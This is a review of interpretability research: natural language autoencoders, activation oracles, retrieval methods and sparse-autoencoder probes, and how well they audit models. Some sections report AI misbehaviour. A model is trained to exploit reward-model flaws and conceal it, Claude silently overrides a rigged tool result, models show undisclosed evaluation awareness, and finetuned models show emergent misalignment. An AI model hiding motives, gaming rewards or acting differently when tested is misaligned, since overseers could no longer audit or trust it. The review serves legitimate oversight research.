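- **The reconstructor** reads only the description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that $h$ came from, followed by a learned linear map (plus an offset) that produces a guess $R(z)$ at the activation.

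Activations are scaled to length 1, and training adjusts both models to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

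Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because it outputs discrete words and the error can't pass back through them as a gradient. Leaving out a logarithm, the reward for a description is $r = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards:

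$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Descriptions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. If two descriptions receive rewards of −0.3 and −0.5, their values of $A_i$ are 1 and −1, without any check of whether either description is true.

### What takes the place of labels

The loss doesn't specify any concepts, but it doesn't require readable text either. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that break off at random points and ask for the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, suggesting types such as grammar, genre and tone. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns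 to produce the activation from the summary.

The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial way of writing, and at the end of training it still writes in the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. Nobody labels prompts by concept, but training starts from another model's predictions of what matters.

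*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much those guesses matter by changing them, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In one experiment, every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. In another experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries.

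| Summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Training removed text that was useless for reconstruction, but it did not correct false statements. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the snippet's last words correctly. An NLA that started from only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a small true part of a summary can account for most of the score.

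This model was small, and the descriptions were short. For Opus 4.6, 64% of the NLA's claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. The NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than in either Qwen run.

### Case studies and their checks

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. This is strong corroboration, because the data can be inspected without relying on the NLA.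 The right labelled contrast would also have been hard to think of beforehand.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this.

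Evaluation awareness is harder to check, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the model as aware in a transcript if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those it never said it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions and under 1% in real conversations.

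Counting a match in any one of 50 descriptions raises the chance of a false alarm, as running many probes together does. False alarms are unlikely to explain the higher figures, because the rate in real conversations is low, but benchmark text might produce more errors than ordinary text.

Two further checks gave the expected results. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested. The steering direction came from comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched control, so a labelled contrast helped validate the unlabelled method.

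Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. Layout misled evaluation probes for the same reason. The measure can also miss awareness. In a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response.

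### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been taught about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. It had also been trained to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviours.

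Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for something that triggered an odd behaviour, then found descriptions that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

The gain is real but depends on the set-up:

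- The NLA started from the audited model's own weights, so the verbaliser could have drawn on the same hidden knowledge instead of reading it from the activation.
- An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.
- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.
- When agents could search the pretraining data alone, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing.

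In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built smaller tests with known answers. Qwen3-8B usually judged a blogger's age group, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that the model had but couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

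Identifying what causes a model's behaviour is harder than finding what the model represents. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLA descriptions did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited property and the behaviour, but explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

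### Confabulation

NLAs often confabulate, meaning they invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. In an example from Qwen, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

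These figures overstate the problem in one respect. A correct claim that the model represents an English-speaking user as Russian would count as unsupported, because the text doesn't mention it. But such claims are hard to trust when the same descriptions contain invented names and quotations.

A description can contain false claims and still allow reconstruction because it can identify an activation without being accurate, as Šekrst and Geld argue. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 40 conversations. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent accounts with one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

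True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the lowest expected error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations that could have produced it. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without any information the mean is zero and the error is 2. A true description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the error remains 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation.

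Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Lek and colleagues found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in the first study and rose as reconstruction improved in the second.

Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes, trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens, check claims against the transcript and look for independent evidence. Deleting true claims worsens the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

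Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that the text contradicted. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, although using the same reward throughout training had made them vague. The reward amounts to labelling claims as true or false, and it can't be used to check claims about reasoning that never appears in the text.

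### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification questions, and predictions of the text before or after the activation. The first two kinds need known answers, but the third can be made from any text.

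The oracles could answer some questions unlike those in training. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without including it in their responses. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. However, it often guessed instead of expressing uncertainty, which its training had not taught it to do.

Using an oracle also requires knowing what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model represents a user as Russian could produce a plausible answer from the question alone, whereas an NLA gets no such cue. Rewording a question changed the scores of oracles they trained themselves by about 10%.

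*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some existing tests, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. The secret-word tests avoid this problem because the words never appear in the prompt.

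### Retrieval without training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained methods find anything that a search of stored activations would miss. Their agent, HARP, uses a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. Given a new activation $a$, but not the text it came from, the agent works as follows:

1. It retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads their text.
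2. It identifies a shared theme and averages the activations that fit, sometimes subtracting the average of others. This gives a unit direction $u$.
3. It ablates that direction from $a$, leaving $a'$.
4. It searches again with $a'$. If the theme has disappeared, it accepts the concept and looks for another.

The second step is a difference in means, with the agent choosing the groups after seeing what the search returned.

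Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle on summaries of US bills and passages from Wikipedia. Each method named five concepts from a passage's average activation. A language model then judged coverage (how much of the passage's specific content the five concepts captured together) and importance (how central and specific each concept was). HARP's coverage was 1.9 times that of the sparse autoencoder and 1.6 times that of the oracle. HARP also had the highest importance scores on both datasets.

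Human choices still affected what HARP could find. The first database contained few legal documents, and the agent did well on the bills only after the researchers added more. The agent's instructions also gave examples of suitable concepts, including "Law and Crime" and "Castles", which may have helped it match the expected answers.

On the secret-word task, the oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and the sparse autoencoder 51%, counting closely related words as correct. HARP came within 7 points of the oracle using a single search, so much of what the oracle does on this task may be retrieval.

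### Turning a description back into a direction

HARP returns a direction with each concept, but an NLA returns only text about one activation. Scoring a token with a direction takes one dot product, whereas an NLA generates roughly 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token is therefore impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The text also doesn't show which part of the activation led to which claim. To count how often a concept occurs, somebody has to define it and another model has to check the descriptions against that definition.

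The reconstructor offers a way back to directions. An investigator edits a description $z$ to get $z'$, and the reconstructor turns both into activations:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z).$$

Adding a suitably scaled $\Delta$ to the original activation then steers the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the couplet about the rabbit by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description. Steering at the end of the first line changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

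The edit could simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't specify an answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

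These edits applied to one token in one prompt. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a reusable direction by editing descriptions at 35 points where a small Qwen model was about to doubt its reasoning. Each edit replaced the predicted next step with a continuation of the solution, and Vitenko averaged the resulting differences. Adding the average at paragraph breaks in other maths problems shortened the output by 45.8% on one benchmark and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

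Vitenko had to decide in advance to look for doubt, so this direction depends on a named concept, as an ordinary difference in means does. It is also unclear how much the NLA's descriptions contributed, because Vitenko did not test pairs of handwritten texts instead.

A verbaliser can also take as input a direction found by another method. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* reports that verbalisers give fairly coherent descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions, although they probably never saw such inputs in training. Nobody yet knows why this works.

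## How labelled and unlabelled methods compare on the same tasks

When researchers already know which concept they want, they can give a labelled and an unlabelled method the same task, such as detecting the concept in new text or steering a model towards it. They can then use labelled examples to measure which method did better. They have no such examples when searching for an unknown concept, so they have to judge each success individually, by asking how somebody found the feature and whether a simpler method would have found it too.

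### Detection on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They expected autoencoders to help most when the training data were scarce or flawed. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to learn 3,584 weights, one per dimension, whereas a few examples might be enough to pick out a latent that already matches the concept.

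Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression trained on the strengths of 16 or 128 latents, computed from the activation at each prompt's last token. These were the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. Both kinds of probe used the same labels, so the experiment tests whether a dictionary learned without labels helps a labelled method, not whether it can replace one.

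Kantamneni and colleagues used five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the candidates. The difference in test AUROC shows what autoencoders add to the other methods, and it can be negative. For example, if an autoencoder probe with a true AUROC of 0.88 happens to score 0.91 on the validation data, it will replace an ordinary probe that scores 0.90 on both sets, and the test result will fall by 0.02.

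With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an autoencoder probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding such probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
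- On eight datasets, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them.

Autoencoders brought no average improvement with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. On the changed prompts, they often did worse than logistic regression.

A latent can be narrower than its automated description. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", separated English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This recovered at most 0.052 of AUROC on the two datasets where it helped, much less than was lost when the prompts changed.

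Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported, in March 2025, that linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting harmful requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

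Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a slight advantage, since a linear probe can already read any direction. These results therefore don't show that the latents are wrong.

### Wins that a better baseline removed

In 2024, Bricken and others at Anthropic reported that autoencoder probes had a small advantage over ordinary probes on one dataset. For the autoencoder probes, they took each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a prompt, instead of its value at the last token. For the ordinary probes, they did the same with each coordinate of the residual stream. That is a weak baseline, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning by itself.

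Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is used to detect the concept. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last one, then fell to 8.7% when both could use every token.

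Goldberg and colleagues found that how tokens are combined can matter a good deal by itself. If a comparison combines tokens differently for the two methods, an effect of that difference can look like an effect of the dictionary.

Autoencoders also seemed good at exposing faults in datasets, but logistic regression flagged many bad labels too, even though it was trained on the faulty dataset. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels.

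The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the language models flagged as mislabelled, presumably because its direction wasn't fitted to the wrong labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall on the corrected labels, so the latent must have been less accurate on the sentences whose CoLA labels were correct.

In another dataset, a latent for full stops separated text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, because the ChatGPT examples more often ended with a full stop and the human examples with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same confound without an autoencoder, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and looking at where it scored highest. The autoencoder's remaining advantages are that public tools already describe its latents and that it can split a difference between two groups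 into several parts, whereas a single probe gives only one direction.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection on two sizes of Gemma 2. Its concepts came from automated descriptions of latents in public autoencoders, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

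For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the user's instruction ($r$), and whether it was fluent ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but an answer that is fluent and relevant and leaves out the concept scores nothing. The table gives averages over both models and two layers of each.

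| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |

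Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but choosing by description selected a different one. This improvement is less impressive because the word-counting classifier did almost as well without using the model's internals. A latent that tracks a few typical words would score highly on these texts.

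The same choice of latent didn't improve steering. The logistic probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. This fits the earlier finding that the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the concept's direction to cancel noise. So labelled methods as a group don't beat autoencoders at steering, though the difference in means does. None of the methods in the table that add a single direction steered nearly as well as telling the model what to write about.

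### Choosing latents with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated autoencoders because the descriptions were poor. They replaced them with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a sports post. They counted a latent as predicting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens.

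They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag, using a version of F1 that punishes false positives heavily. With $TP$ the tagged posts that the latent caught, $FN$ those it missed, $FP$ the false positives, and $\pi$ the share of posts with the tag, the score is

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = 999\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 posts have the tag, $w$ is about 53. A latent that detects 40 of them with one false positive scores 0.56. A latent that detects 25 with no false positives scores 0.67, so the procedure ranks it higher. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and latents with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

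On several forums, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on that model. Written instructions still worked better. Skipping the check for whether a latent influences the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen for what they respond to usually had the expected effect as well.

This revises the AxBench result but doesn't overturn it. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which the autoencoder had a good latent, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, and the simpler tags improved the results of written instructions too. The study does show that some latents are good steering vectors and that labelled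 data can be used to find them.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples as well, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the tokens that their output vectors promote. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the selection. An investigator still has to say what to look for, but doesn't have to collect examples of it or train anything.

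These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered about as well as trained methods. The classifiers may detect better because they can combine many weak clues and learn where to put the threshold, which a single neuron cannot do. Steering only requires a vector that later layers respond to, and they may respond to a neuron's output vector because the model regularly adds it to the residual stream.

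Investigators can also use neurons to compare a model directly before and after further training, because neuron 500 of a given layer occupies the same place in both versions. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to look for the neurons behind planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours that training had added. They also examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped explain how.

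These comparisons need a second model but no concept labels. The original model takes the place of the negative prompts used in a labelled design.

### Finding a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and others at Anthropic, reports the best-known test of discovery. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the same kind of hidden objective already described for Claude Haiku 3.5. The model exploited even flaws that were only described in its training documents. Four teams who did not know the objective or how the model had been trained then looked for worrying behaviours and their causes.

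Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. An investigator can use a sparse autoencoder to trace an odd response to its cause by checking which latents are active on the response, looking up the text that activates those latents most strongly, and identifying what that text has in common. In this case, some of the text described flaws in reward models.

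The teams knew that there was probably something to find, and they could start from the model's odd habits. A labelled contrast could have captured one of those habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the resulting direction would have represented chocolate rather than the motive. To build a contrast for the motive itself, somebody would have had to suspect it first. That was possible, since gaming the reward is a familiar worry in AI safety and a language model asked to list possible hidden motives might well include it.

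The autoencoder may not have been necessary either. Its latents were informative partly because they pointed to documents in the training data, which the teams could also search directly. The experiment shows that latents can lead investigators to a motive nobody had told them about, but not how often they would do so when nobody has a reason to look or when the training data are unavailable. In a similar audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that AI agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data.

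### Persona features

A second case started from a known behaviour with an unknown cause. Models that developers train on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, sometimes begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and others at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They proceeded roughly as follows:

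1. Run GPT-4o on the same test questions before and after the harmful training, and record how active each autoencoder latent is.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most.
3. Steer the model with each of these and measure how often its answers become misaligned.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the latents with the largest effects.

The latent with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the retrained models behave better. Other latents on the list concerned sarcasm and satire. The investigators found this explanation using the autoencoder, without anyone having written prompts about villains or sarcasm.

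The search still relied on labels for the behaviour twice, when the researchers chose questions that bring out misalignment and when a grader judged the steered answers. They also had a before-and-after comparison, which gives a difference in means without an autoencoder. But that difference combines every feature whose average strength changed into one vector. An autoencoder is meant to separate those features so that investigators can test and read each one individually.

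A labelled method could have found a useful direction here. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and others extracted a misalignment direction from one retrained model's activations and used it to reduce misalignment in others. The persona-vector pipeline could also produce a direction for "evil" from a short description of the trait. These methods don't directly provide the explanation for the behaviour, namely that the retraining strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned. An investigator might have reached that idea by reading the texts that score highest along the labelled direction, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe for machine-written text. No published comparison has tested whether the single direction would have been enough.

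### Choosing a unit with labels is supervision

Many evaluations of unlabelled methods take a labelled concept, find the unit that predicts it best, and report that unit's score. They therefore use labels to choose the unit, even though the method learned its directions without them. Picking one latent out of 131,072 takes the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. That is far less information than labels contribute to an ordinary probe with thousands of weights, but in AxBench, using labels to pick the latent raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917.

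Choosing a unit and testing it on the same examples, known as double dipping, inflates its score. With 50 prompts in each class, the best of 16,384 independent units that have nothing to do with the concept will typically reach an AUROC of about 0.73. On new test prompts, its AUROC falls back to about 0.5. Testing on new prompts corrects the inflation, but the unit was still chosen using labels, so even a high score is little evidence of what an investigator without labels would have found.

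Such evaluations are also limited to concepts that somebody has labelled. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 concepts. One method recovers 90 of them and nothing else, while another recovers 70, along with 40 real features that nobody has described. The benchmark ranks the first method higher, although the second is better at discovery. Developers who tune their methods on the benchmark will move them towards concepts that people already have. This is one reason Peng and colleagues propose judging autoencoders on discovery separately from detection and steering.

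### Judging a feature that nobody has labelled

Researchers have several ways to assess a unit without a labelled concept to compare it with. Each leaves something important unchecked.

**Automated interpretation** tests whether a language model can describe what activates a unit. Earlier experiments showed that random networks and partly random dictionaries can score well on this, so a good score doesn't mean that the unit reflects anything the model learned. Descriptions can also miss what a unit does. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a person searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

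**Prediction on new text** is a stricter test because the description has to work on text that wasn't used to write it. Tigges and colleagues, whose descriptions of neurons could be used to tell activating passages from random ones, also had a language model write new text from each description. Some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description captures something the neuron responds to, but weaker evidence that the description is complete. If a neuron responds to both tornadoes and Colorado, text written from a description that mentions only Colorado will still activate it strongly. Predicting when a unit is active also doesn't show how the model uses it.

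**Causal effects** address that gap. Jørgensen and Hansen prefer steering as a test because an odd dataset can make a latent seem to have a meaning it lacks, whereas the effect on the output doesn't depend on that dataset. They also describe steering as "controlled damage", and a damaged model may do things it would never do otherwise. Someone also has to interpret the effect. In their experiments, the language model judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to answers about a closely related topic, or even the right one. Judging a change in the output against a named concept makes the test depend on names again. Measuring only the size of the change avoids this, but doesn't show what the feature represents.

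Testing for **recurrence** doesn't require naming the features. A feature that appears in two autoencoders with different random starting weights is less likely to be an accident of one run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes such a test for two autoencoders with 262,144 latents each, trained on the output of one MLP in Gemma 3 4B. Only 4.8% of the latents recurred, and 76% of those closely matched single neurons. The table shows how the two kinds of latent differed.

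| Kind of latent | Share of all latents | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a single neuron | 4.4% | 83.4% |
| Doesn't match a neuron | 95.6% | 1.2% |

Selecting for recurrence here mostly returns neurons, which an investigator could have studied without training an autoencoder. The other 95.6% of features may still be meaningful, since a dictionary this large may divide the same activations differently each time it is trained. But recurrence can't show which of them are meaningful, and earlier experiments showed that it favours common features.

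**Planted features** are the closest thing to known correct answers for testing a method. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which each MLP's output is, by design, the sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. Researchers can measure how close a method's directions are to these vectors. They compared an autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict that output from the MLP's input through a sparse layer. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions were on average 52.6% more similar to the true vectors. In an ordinary model, they could have measured only the error. The result favours methods that use the model's computation as well as its activations, but the model was built to have sparse neurons, and a method that succeeds there may do worse where features are spread over many neurons.

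Hidden objectives and backdoors are another kind of planted feature, which test the whole investigation rather than the directions alone. They may be too easy to find. Minder and others reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that steering with this change produces text resembling the training data. A method could succeed by detecting this change, which a behaviour learned gradually from varied data might not produce. Mixing the planted examples with a lot of ordinary training data makes the test more realistic, but it may also weaken the planted behaviour.
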